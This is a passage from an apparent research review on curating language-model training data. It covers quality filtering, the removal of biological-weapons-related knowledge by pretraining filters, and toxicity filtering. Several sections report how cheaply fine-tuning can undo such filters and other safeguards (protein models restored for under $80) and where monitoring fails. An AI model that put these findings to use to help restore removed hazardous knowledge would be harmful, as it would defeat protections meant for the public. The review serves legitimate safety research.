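| Web text before quality rules and deduplication | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| The Pile (curated sources and some web text) | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| Web text after quality rules only | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Models trained on RefinedWeb outperformed those trained on The Pile at both model sizes tested. In larger runs, RefinedWeb models matched GPT-3, which was trained on a private curated collection. Penedo and colleagues concluded that curation "is not a silver bullet".

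"Curated" here meant that someone had chosen the sources, and web pages made up only 18% of The Pile. The comparison therefore did not test human against automatic judgement of the same documents. The unprocessed web text did slightly worse than The Pile, so the web data's advantage came from cleaning. When the team applied their rules and deduplication to The Pile, the smaller model's score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%, which closed almost two-thirds of the gap with the cleaned web text. Much of the apparent failure of curation came from not removing duplicates, a task that any trained curator would recognise.

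People also made important choices inside the "automatic" pipeline. Penedo and colleagues found that common blocklists of web addresses included popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites, so they revised the blocklists, wrote a weighted list of words for scoring addresses, and avoided machine-learned quality filters in case these added bias. These choices were a form of appraisal, although engineers made them. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the same group still used curated material for 16% of its final training mixture of 3.5 trillion tokens, and the other 84% was web text.

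### Documents that people like and models don't need

*DataComp-LM* contains a more direct test of human judgement. Its team asked 16 English-speaking graduate students and professors of AI to judge whether each document in a sample would be a good candidate for training a language model. They then measured how closely the choices of various quality filters matched these judgements, and how well models performed when trained on the data each filter selected.

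ROC-AUC, the measure of agreement, is the chance that a filter gives a higher score to a randomly chosen document people approved than to one they rejected. Guessing would score 50%. AskLLM, a filter that asks a language model whether a document is useful for training, agreed best with the human judges, at about 82%. But a model trained on the documents it selected scored only about 28.5% on a set of ability benchmarks, while several simpler classifiers produced models that scored over 31%. The best and worst of those simpler classifiers had the same level of agreement with the judges, about 73%.

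So a filter's agreement with human judges didn't predict whether it would produce the better model. This doesn't show that human selection fails, because nobody trained a model on documents the judges had picked themselves. The judges were AI researchers, the people who usually curate training data, so if anything the test casts doubt on their intuitions. It didn't test the intuitions of professional curators.

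A document that people rate highly may not help a model. A reader judges one page at a time, but a model learns from the whole collection, so the thousandth excellent essay on one subject may add less than a mediocre page on another. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) therefore had to balance quality against diversity in *QuRating*. Readers also reward good prose, but Xu and colleagues report that selecting documents for writing style in *QuRating* made a model better at predicting text while hardly improving its scores on other tasks.

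A third reason has to do with how quality classifiers work. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers that learn to tell a small set of trusted documents from an ordinary web crawl. If *p*<sub>trusted</sub> is how common a kind of document is in the trusted set and *p*<sub>crawl</sub> is how common it is in the crawl, an ideal classifier gives it the score

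*p*<sub>trusted</sub> / (*p*<sub>trusted</sub> + *p*<sub>crawl</sub>).

Suppose that encyclopedia-style biographies make up 4% of both the trusted set and the crawl, so the classifier scores them 0.5. Step-by-step explanations make up 1% of the trusted set and 0.1% of the crawl, so they score 0.91. Biographies are four times as common as explanations in the set that people chose as a model of quality, but the explanations score higher because the classifier gives its highest scores to text that is least like the crawl.

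Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by training models with 350 million parameters on increasingly selective samples. Scores on a test of school science questions generally rose, but the models often became worse at predicting the trusted documents. In some cases the filtered crawl was better training data than the trusted set. A filter based on an expert's carefully assembled collection may therefore select rather different documents, which may even be an advantage if the only aim is a high score.

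### Whether the same would hold for harm

Neither RefinedWeb nor DataComp-LM tested whether the resulting models harmed anyone. Penedo and colleagues scored RefinedWeb with Perspective and found it about as toxic as The Pile, but they note that Perspective's definition of toxicity, which covers rude or disrespectful text, leaves out social bias and other harms. They didn't measure the toxicity of the models' output.

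The findings about quality probably apply to some harms better than to others. A reader can see whether a page insults someone or gives a stranger's home address, but not whether training on it would improve a benchmark score. People's judgement is the only test of whether text is offensive, so a filter cannot be right about offensiveness if every informed reader thinks it is wrong. The work on annotators' beliefs shows that the difficulty is deciding whose judgement to use.

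Expertise helps only partly with filtering dangerous knowledge. A specialist can recognise a hazardous laboratory method that an engineer would take for routine, and some biology filters use expert labels. But a specialist who reads one document can't tell whether the model will learn the same method from others. Harmful behaviour may not come from any document that looks suspicious, so human readers could predict it as poorly as they predicted benchmark scores.

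### Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models to judge training text. For *QuRating*, Wettig and colleagues chose four qualities that people value in a text: writing style, the expertise it requires, facts and trivia, and educational value. They had a language model compare pairs of documents on each quality and used the results to select 30 billion tokens. Their best model, trained on text chosen for educational value, did about as well as one trained for 50% more steps on randomly selected text.

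To rely less on human intuition, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DataMan*, asked GPT-4 to explain why a language model predicted some documents unusually well or unusually badly. From the explanations they derived 13 criteria, including accuracy, originality and "sensitivity", and added an overall score. GPT-4 rated 35,700 documents on all of these, and the researchers trained DataMan, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to imitate the ratings, which it did with an accuracy of about 80%. DataMan then rated a collection of 447 billion tokens. Models trained on its selections outperformed those trained with the best earlier selection method by 0.4% to 4.3% on ten tasks.

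Peng and colleagues had only five people score a set of twenty documents, ten that others had rated highly and ten that others had rated poorly. GPT-4 agreed with the majority over 95% of the time. Because the documents were chosen for being clearly good or clearly bad, this result can't show how a rater handles difficult ones, and the team itself calls for a more rigorous method.

The GPT-4 ratings cost $13,858, or about 39 cents a document. At five minutes per document, human experts would have needed 2,975 hours, which is less than two years of full-time work for one person. That would cost more, but a large developer could easily afford it. Experts could therefore label all the training data for a rater of this kind.

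The same approach has spread to other languages. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) describes small models that learn from a language model's ratings, with minimal human supervision, to select text that improves the models trained on it. This could help with the smaller languages in which Kreutzer and colleagues found faulty data, if the rater understands those languages better than the earlier developers did.

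*CritiQ* (2025) involves people earlier in the process. Annotators compare pairs of documents, and the method infers from their choices which criteria they seem to be applying. The paper describes this as less biased than writing criteria by hand, but acknowledges that it can't eliminate the annotators' own biases. It reports tests in three specific domains, with a model of only 3 billion parameters, and describes guiding such comparisons for general text as an open problem.

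Few studies compare language models and domain experts on the same data. A recent one, *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, used four versions of a collection of question-and-answer text made from recorded speech. Four language models and six human experts ranked the versions in the same order of quality, so the models could have replaced the experts without changing the ranking. But the ranking was a poor guide to usefulness, because the better-rated versions didn't help a system find the right passage when answering questions and didn't contain more new knowledge. Agreement is also easier to reach on four collections than on thousands of individual documents. The experiment didn't examine harm.

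### Decisions that still need an expert

If a language model can apply a definition about as well as a person can, expertise is most valuable in deciding what the definition should be. Peng and colleagues let GPT-4 propose the criteria, which is reasonable for improving performance but a poor way to decide whether a patient's swearing belongs in the data, because nothing in that procedure represents the patient. Someone has to choose whose interests count, as in the appraisal policy for the health forum.

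Disputed cases also need people to judge them. In the 2019 experiment on dialect, pairs of crowd workers agreed 76% of the time on whether a tweet could offend anyone. If about a quarter of DataMan's 35,700 documents were also disputed, a panel spending ten minutes on each disputed document would finish in about 1,500 hours. The panel could record its reasons as precedents for later cases.

An independent test set may be the most valuable thing an expert can make. When a language model supplies both the training labels and the test labels, the test will miss whatever the model misses, just as the poaching team's test missed attacks far from the road. *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021) studied fear speech, meaning messages that stir up fear of a community, in Indian WhatsApp groups. Two doctoral students with experience of harmful content labelled 500 posts, settled their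 differences by discussion, and used the resulting labels to train seven undergraduates. In the second round, most of the undergraduates correctly identified at least 70% of the fear speech, but some still missed more than a quarter of what the experts had found.

The experts' set included 169 examples of fear speech, which is too few to measure a filter's recall precisely. If a filter caught 90% of them, its true recall could be from about 85% to 95%. The experts would have to label well over a thousand harmful examples to tell a filter with 90% recall from one with 93%.

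### An experiment with curators and engineers

None of these studies compares trained curators with engineers given the same corpus and budget, and that comparison is needed to show that curation expertise reduces harm.

1. The organisers choose a web collection of perhaps 30 billion tokens, large enough that no team can read it.
2. Teams of two curators and teams of two engineers each get 400 hours, the same computing budget and the same language model to use as a rater. Engineers help the curators with code, and their time counts towards the budget.
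3. Each team writes a policy, labels examples and submits a filter that removes exactly 5% of the tokens. Fixing the amount prevents a team from winning just by deleting more.
4. A separate panel, including people from groups the text describes, labels a hidden test set without knowing which team removed what. It agrees on its definitions before any team starts.
5. The organisers train the same small model on every filtered dataset, on a random 95% of the collection and on the unfiltered original. They test the models for abusive output, leaked personal details, treatment of different dialects and general ability.

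The number of teams matters more than the number of documents, because two curators can reasonably disagree, as those at ICPSR did. At the usual 5% significance and 80% power, each side needs roughly 16/*d*<sup>2</sup> teams, where *d* is the average difference between curators and engineers, measured in standard deviations between teams. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation would take about 16 teams of each kind, and half a standard deviation about 64. Training 32 small models is feasible, since Marin trained over a thousand to choose one mixture. Paying 64 people for five weeks each would cost more than the training.

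An extra study arm would test whether curators' expertise can be passed on in writing. Engineers in this arm would build a filter from a policy written by curators. If they did as well as the curators, the written policy would be enough, but if they did worse, a developer would need curators on hand to interpret it.

A cheaper version could stop after the fourth step and compare only the datasets. This would show whether expertise changes curation decisions and the resulting datasets, but not whether it changes how the models behave. Small models would also be a weak test for dangerous knowledge, because they may be unable to use it even when it is in their training data.

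Existing studies suggest that curators might not catch many more harmful documents, because language models already find the obvious abuse for both kinds of team. The teams seem more likely to differ in which harmless documents they remove by mistake, because a cue about dialect made a large difference to untrained workers' mistakes of this kind. An experiment that measured only how much harmful text remained could miss most of the benefit of using curators.

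## Training experiments that remove dangerous knowledge

Experiments on dangerous knowledge give the clearest evidence that filtering training data changes a model's knowledge. Researchers train one model on an unfiltered dataset and a second, identical model on a filtered version, usually adding other text to the filtered version so that both models train on the same amount. They then test both models on the hazardous topic and on several measures of general ability. If the filtered model does worse on the hazardous topic and about as well on everything else, the filter is the likely cause, because the models differ only in their training data.

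Some teams add a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the filtered model on text about the hazardous topic and measure how much training it needs to match the unfiltered one. The test matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it. Filtering offers little protection if a user can restore the missing knowledge with a small amount of training.

None of these experiments compares an expert's filter with an engineer's, though experts supplied some of the material.

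### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep a language model from learning biology relevant to biological weapons. They took their definition of the topic from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test written by subject experts. The test covers knowledge that is related to such weapons but fairly harmless in itself, and it comes with 24,453 scientific papers on the hazardous topics and a larger set on general biology.

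The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178. To build the blocklist, a language model read 15,231 of the papers, picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, and checked that each was relevant to biological risk. The second stage is a classifier that reviews the flagged documents and clears those that merely sound technical. It was trained on 198,184 examples. About 37% came with labels from the expert-curated collections, and language models rewrote or labelled the rest.

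The team's "strong" filter used only the blocklist. It deleted every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. The "weak" filter did the same in that stage but used the classifier in a shorter final stage with more scientific text, where it removed 4.96% of documents, compared with 9.36% for the strong filter. Experts labeled some of the classifier's training data, but they influenced the strong filter only by choosing the papers from which the language model drew the blocklist's terms.

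On a labelled test set that included web pages, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision on the pretraining data was probably much lower, because documents on the hazardous topics are rarer there. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version of the filter that deleted a document only if the classifier's confidence was fairly high. This version deleted just 0.94% of pretraining documents. If the true share of documents on the hazardous topics is close to that, about eight in nine of the documents that the strong filter deleted were off topic, or about 31 million in a collection of 410 million.

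Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering added only 0.83% to the training compute, even when the team used both stages of the filter throughout. The table shows the main results. In the second test, the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them. Guessing would score 25% on either hazardous-topic test.

| Filter | Hazardous topic, multiple choice | Hazardous topic, no options shown | General ability, average of four tests |
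| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the models couldn't see the answer options, the strong filter reduced the score to the level of guessing. On multiple choice, the filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, probably in part through test technique. The team found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, and that three other language models scored over 50% without seeing the questions. They removed the 405 questions that all three models guessed correctly, but the remaining questions may contain subtler clues.

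The models' general ability hardly changed. The model trained with the weak filter had a higher average score, but this came mostly from one test, in which models predict the last word of a passage. The higher average is therefore poor evidence that filtering improves a model.

Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. The filtered models still resisted learning the hazardous topics after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about them. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles also undid the best of the earlier safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the hazardous knowledge. This helps honest developers, who might otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

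O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the data may be the bigger obstacle. WMDP's tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to gather than this relatively harmless substitute.

Filtering did not help when the prompt contained the information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. A model that can search the web could therefore use facts that it never learned. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on the hazardous topic, reduced the models' ability to use supplied text. Filtering and circuit breaking together worked better than either alone, but no combination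 withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document by searching may not gain much from having a model read it.

The team also tried teaching the model false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than missing ones. This didn't improve on filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous topic.

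The experiment's main weakness is that the filter, the test and the relearning data all came from the same collection of papers. The test's creators used some of these papers to write its questions, and O'Brien and colleagues used a large share of them to build the blocklist. A filter built this way should do well on that test but might do worse on a hazardous subject the experts left out. The shared source also made the relearning attack harder to withstand, because the simulated attacker had text that closely matched the questions.

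The results provide little evidence about the value of expert labels. The weak filter did about as well as the strong one while deleting fewer documents, which suggests that the classifier was useful. To find out whether the experts' labels made it useful, the team would have had to train a second classifier using only labels from language models.

### What a 33% reduction means

The AI developer Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%.

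The accuracy itself fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. On a four-option test, guessing gives 25%, so Chen and colleagues counted only the part of each score above that level:

- Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above guessing
- Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above guessing
- Reduction: (8.7 − 5.8) / 8.7 = 33%

The 33% figure is a reasonable measure of lost knowledge, but it is easy to misread. The filtered model answered about three fewer questions correctly in every hundred and retained two-thirds of the knowledge the test could detect. Calculated the same way, the reduction on multiple choice in *Deep Ignorance* was 42% with the strong filter and 50% with the weak one. The experiments aren't directly comparable because their models, topics and question selection differed. Chen and colleagues give a margin of ±0.4 points for each score, so the reduction is probably real but could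 easily be a few percentage points larger or smaller. They also tested several thresholds and reported the 33% for the one they preferred, which may slightly overstate the filter's effect.

At that threshold, they found no significant loss on general knowledge, science, mathematics, code or prose. They did not report the model's size, and they left the study of relearning to future work.

The researchers' choice of classifier is more informative about curation. They had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless ones, then compared several classifiers on them. The best, a large language model following written instructions about what to flag, scored 0.96 on a measure that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

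The large model took too much compute to run on the whole pretraining dataset, so Chen and colleagues scanned the data with the small model and tried adding the large one as a second step. With both models, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's score on harmful knowledge rose slightly. They suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic documents in their test, and that harm may be too subtle to define in simple instructions.

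An independent test set labelled by specialists might have exposed the problem before Chen and colleagues trained any models. They did not try one, and the filter they finally chose worked without it. They manually reviewed samples of what it flagged and found that these matched the information they wanted to remove.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Both teams deleted whole documents, which wastes a lot of text when only a sentence or two is hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

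Suppose a 1,000-word article about a farm includes 40 words on a disease carried by its vegetables. A document filter must keep or delete the whole article. A token filter can replace the 40 words with a placeholder, so the model still learns from the other 960. In a milder version, the 40 words stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They also answered patients' questions badly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

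Their best-known figure is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning that an unfiltered model needed only about one seven-thousandth of the training compute to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Both slowdowns grew with model size. They measure how far filtering sets a model back during pretraining, not the compute needed to relearn medicine afterwards.

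Rathi and Radford measured relearning separately by fine-tuning the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. They compared filtering with an "unlearning" method, which trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens to recover as the unlearned model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller advantage over unlearning here than in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two teams used different unlearning methods, subjects and tests.

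A model that knows no medicine may still answer medical questions, and a confident false answer could hurt someone. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained their models to refuse such questions. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A developer who filters out a subject would need to check for both false answers and needless refusals.

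Rathi and Radford labelled the training text with automated tools instead of medical experts. They used one tool to break a language model's internal activity into separate features, and had another language model pick out the features that concerned medicine. They counted a word as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one less strongly and stood next to a word they had already counted. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to score the whole dataset.

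They also flipped some labels at random to test how much bad labels matter. When the labels were fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Developers can partly compensate by removing more text and training a larger model, though the model loses some general ability. These results are the best evidence in these experiments that label quality affects the finished model. But an expert would do better by avoiding systematic mistakes, such as missing an entire type of hazardous method, and random flips don't simulate those.

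Experts could label whole documents instead of marking every word, because a classifier trained on document labels was only slightly worse at picking out medical words than one trained on word-by-word labels. At five minutes per document, seven specialists could label all 128,000 documents in the training collection in about a year.

### Protein models and an 80-dollar repair

Protein language models are among the models that worry biosecurity researchers. They train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of ordinary language, and learn by predicting hidden amino acids. These models help scientists understand and design proteins, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. Developers usually release them as open-weight models, and some developers have left viral data out of the training set as a precaution.

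Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested whether the effects of removing viral proteins from training data last. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without these proteins.

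Filtering worked selectively, at least in the larger models. In one test, researchers compared models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory measurements. At the largest size, filtering out all viruses lowered the average correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and had almost no effect for other proteins. The gap grew with model size because unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got bigger. However, one family of viruses accounted for most of the loss, and performance on some other families hardly changed.

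The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed. A filtered model of the largest size matched its unfiltered counterpart at predicting viral sequences after the equivalent of 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip, costing $47 to $79. Restoring the ability to predict mutations, which is closer to practical use, cost about a third as much. Fine-tuning slightly reduced performance on other proteins. These costs exclude finding and preparing the sequences, but most of the sequences are public.

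Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the right data. They trained only one model of each kind and stopped earlier than the original model's developers did. Longer training would probably have increased the effect of filtering.

### Why the durability results differ

"Resists 10,000 steps" and "undone for 80 dollars" sound like opposite findings, but they describe similar amounts of computing. A standard estimate of the calculations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the relearning test in *Deep Ignorance*, that gives

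6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 13 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations.

Maiwald and colleagues needed between 14 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 24 × 10<sup>18</sup> floating-point operations to restore their largest model. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if a suitable dataset were available. They assume that recovery requires the 10,000 training steps in that paper, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant at that point. On either reading, an individual could afford the computing.

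| Experiment | Largest model | Text or data for relearning | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, text | Specialist papers linked to the test | Still resistant after 10,000 steps |
| Chen and colleagues | Size not disclosed, text | Not tested | Unknown |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters, text | Public medical papers | Token removal took 13 times as many tokens to undo as unlearning |
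| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion parameters, proteins | The removed sequences, mostly public | Ability restored for $47 to $79 |

The teams also judged filters by different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with safeguards that fail within a few hundred steps, so a filter that lasted for 10,000 looked strong. Maiwald and colleagues measured the dollar cost of defeating a filter, which can be low even when the filter holds up far better than the alternatives.

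The availability of data probably matters more than the cost of computing. Anyone can download viral sequences in a standard format, ready for training, but assembling a text collection on a hazardous subject takes expert knowledge, and someone with that knowledge may not need the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how good such a collection has to be. If a few thousand ordinary textbook pages were enough, their argument would be much weaker. Curation skill could also help an attacker find and clean the documents faster.

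The type of model may also matter. In biological models, some dangerous knowledge may survive filtering because sequences from permitted organisms can resemble those the developer removed. Scale AI, a data company that worked with Princeton University and others, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover it. Maiwald and colleagues found some evidence that knowledge does not transfer easily, since their models needed data from a family of viruses to become good at predicting that family.

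The evidence on larger models is mixed. Larger protein models cost more to restore and needed a larger share of their original training tokens to relearn, but Rathi and Radford found that this share fell with size in their text models. One possible reason is that they gave larger models more training text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every protein model the same amount of data. If the cost of restoring a protein model kept rising in proportion to its size, a model 100 times larger than the biggest one tested would cost about $5,000 to $8,000 to restore, which might stop a casual user but not a determined group.

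### Knowledge in a removable module

Filtering the training data produces one model with one set of gaps in its knowledge. A developer who wanted one version for the public and another for a vaccine laboratory would have to pretrain two models, which is very expensive at the largest sizes. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, an alternative that Anthropic developed with the research company AE Studio.

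GRAM adds a separate group of artificial neurons, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, it learns in the usual way. When it trains on text about virology, for example, it can use everything it has learned to make predictions, but only the virology module changes. The knowledge therefore collects in that module, and the developer can later delete it or leave it in place for trusted users. The experiments used four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language. Since each module could be on or off, one training run produced 16 possible versions of the model.

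The team tested models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. Deleting a module removed the subject about as well as filtering did, without harming general performance, and left the model about as resistant to relearning the subject as filtering did. The team measured how well the models predicted text, but did not test what they could do with the knowledge. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used GRAM in any of its production models.

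GRAM still depends on curation, because someone has to decide which documents count as virology. But wrongly treating a document as hazardous does less damage than it does with a filter. If a filter removes a paper on vaccine design by mistake, no version of the model can learn from it, whereas if GRAM sends the paper to the virology module by mistake, trusted users still benefit from it. A curator could therefore define the sensitive category more broadly. Labeling a hazardous document as ordinary text is as serious a mistake as before, because the general part of the model then learns from it, and nobody will delete that part.

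GRAM's advantage is smaller for open-weight models. A developer can publish the version without the module, but legitimate researchers who download it also get a model that lacks knowledge of the subject, unless the developer gives them the full version separately.

### How narrow a filter can be

A narrow filter would ideally remove a few dangerous facts and leave the surrounding science intact, but it is reasonable to doubt that this is possible. Anthropic says that some hazardous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. A capable model might work out a missing fact from related knowledge, or learn it from the few documents the filter missed.

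The experiments give some support to each side. Maiwald and colleagues found evidence for narrow filters when they compared a filter that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans with one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. With a 650-million-parameter model, the narrow filter removed 0.11% of the data and the broad one removed 4.8%, about 42 times as much. But the broad filter had only 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins as a whole. Narrower filters also left the model's performance on other virus families largely intact.

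*Deep Ignorance* provides some evidence that a filter doesn't have to be perfect. If 0.94% of its pretraining documents were on the hazardous topics and the blocklist missed just under 2% of those, roughly 70,000 stayed in the data. Even so, the model scored no better than guessing when it couldn't see the answer options. The estimate of 70,000 assumes that the classifier was right and that the blocklist missed web documents at the same rate as in the test.

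However, filtering does reduce performance in neighbouring subjects. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly harmed chemistry and biology, and Rathi and Radford's token filters slightly reduced biology scores. The average scores in *Deep Ignorance* could also hide losses that matter to particular people. Its blocklist includes ordinary medical terms such as "microcephaly" and "immunosuppressive therapies". The filter could remove a transplant patient's post on a health forum if it contained two such terms, and the general tests would probably not detect the loss. An audit like the one of C4's blocklist would show which kinds of medical writing the filter removed.

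Experiments on small models can't easily show whether filtering would work on more capable ones. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they accept that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently large model might learn a dangerous skill from a handful of documents that the filter missed or a few examples in a prompt. They argue that filtering would still be useful then, because a model that has to work out a missing fact writes out more of its reasoning, which gives monitoring software more chances to detect a problem. This argument applies to models that developers run on their own servers, but not to open-weight models, because users can turn the monitoring off.

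Specialists matter most here, too, in deciding what to remove. An engineer can measure how much text each threshold removes and how the scores change, but a virologist is better placed to judge which missing step would stop someone and which deleted papers a hospital would need. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this question by adopting an existing test as their target, and they acknowledge that a real developer would have to define the boundary. They also suspect that filtering works better for precise knowledge, which depends on a small share of documents, than for behaviour.

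### From test scores to harm

None of these teams measured whether filtering prevents injury. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly measure a model's ability to help with a weapon. Maiwald and colleagues say the same of their own scores, and add that no benchmark yet exists for converting such scores into estimates of biological risk for this kind of model.

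A lower score could overstate the benefit of removing dangerous knowledge, because someone trying to cause harm also needs materials, equipment, practical skill and time, and can look up many facts without a model. If practical skill is the main obstacle, a model that answers 35% of the questions correctly may be no safer than one that answers 43%. The score can also understate the benefit, because the test weights every question equally, while one missing detail might make an entire project fail.

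A randomised trial would come closer to measuring harm, because it would count completed tasks instead of correct answers. Researchers would assign people without laboratory training to use a filtered model, an unfiltered model or only a search engine, then ask them to complete safe tasks that need skills similar to those used in dangerous work. The trial would have to be large, because most novices would probably fail whatever help they had. If 10% succeeded with the unfiltered model and 5% with the filtered one, researchers would need about 435 people in each of those two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The trial would also need the search-engine group because, if its members did as well as those with the unfiltered model, filtering would prevent almost no harm.

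## Training experiments on toxicity and behaviour, and harmful data that looks harmless

Leaving text on a hazardous subject out of the training data reduces a model's knowledge of that subject, as the developer intends. Removing abusive text also reduces a model's knowledge, but this can be a drawback, because a model trained on little abuse is worse at recognising it. Researchers who study toxicity therefore have to measure both how a model tends to behave and how well it can still recognise abuse.

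### The price of removing toxic text

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on versions of C4 and The Pile that differed in age, sources or filtering. Most of the toxicity filters removed documents that the Perspective classifier scored above a chosen threshold. The researchers then measured how often each model produced toxic text, and how well it identified toxic text after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The table shows the C4 results as changes from the model trained on all the data.

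| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C4's word list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Perspective, moderate threshold | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Perspective, strictest threshold | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Reversed, removing the least toxic text | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output, and the average drop in the model's ability to recognise toxic text was fairly small. But most of that drop came from the hardest tests. Accuracy on one set of examples designed to fool classifiers fell from 84.2% to 75.6%, while accuracy on an easier set hardly changed. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not restore the lost accuracy, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model to moderate a website.

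The moderate Perspective filter did about as well as the word list while removing a third less data. However, the comparison is biased in Perspective's favour, because Longpre and colleagues also used it to evaluate the models' output.

Quality filters improved most question-answering scores but made the models' output more toxic, so a curator can't assume that well-written text will produce a well-behaved model. Books may be part of the reason, since they scored high for quality but also contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. Removing books from The Pile cut toxic output by 6.2% and lowered average question-answering scores by 2.7%. But removing the highest-quality documents from C4 also increased toxic output, so quality scores can't fully explain the effect.

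### Adding abuse to make a model less abusive

Most developers now give their models safety training after pretraining, but Longpre and colleagues did not. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) included this step in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed 20 billion tokens of C4, and added text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts, in proportions from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice, then tried several ways of making it less toxic.

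The table compares models trained without 4chan text to models whose training data was 10% 4chan text. Perspective toxicity scores run from 0 (least toxic) to 100 (most toxic).

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
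| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic, as Longpre and colleagues would have predicted, but it made every treatment work better. The benefit was large for steering and preference training, and small for ordinary fine-tuning. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and it rose again at higher shares.

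Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. Li and colleagues suggest that it works better when the model represents toxicity separately from other concepts. They call the overlap between concepts entanglement, and define it for concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*<sub>i</sub> = max<sub>j≠i</sub> |*v*<sub>i</sub> · *v*<sub>j</sub>|

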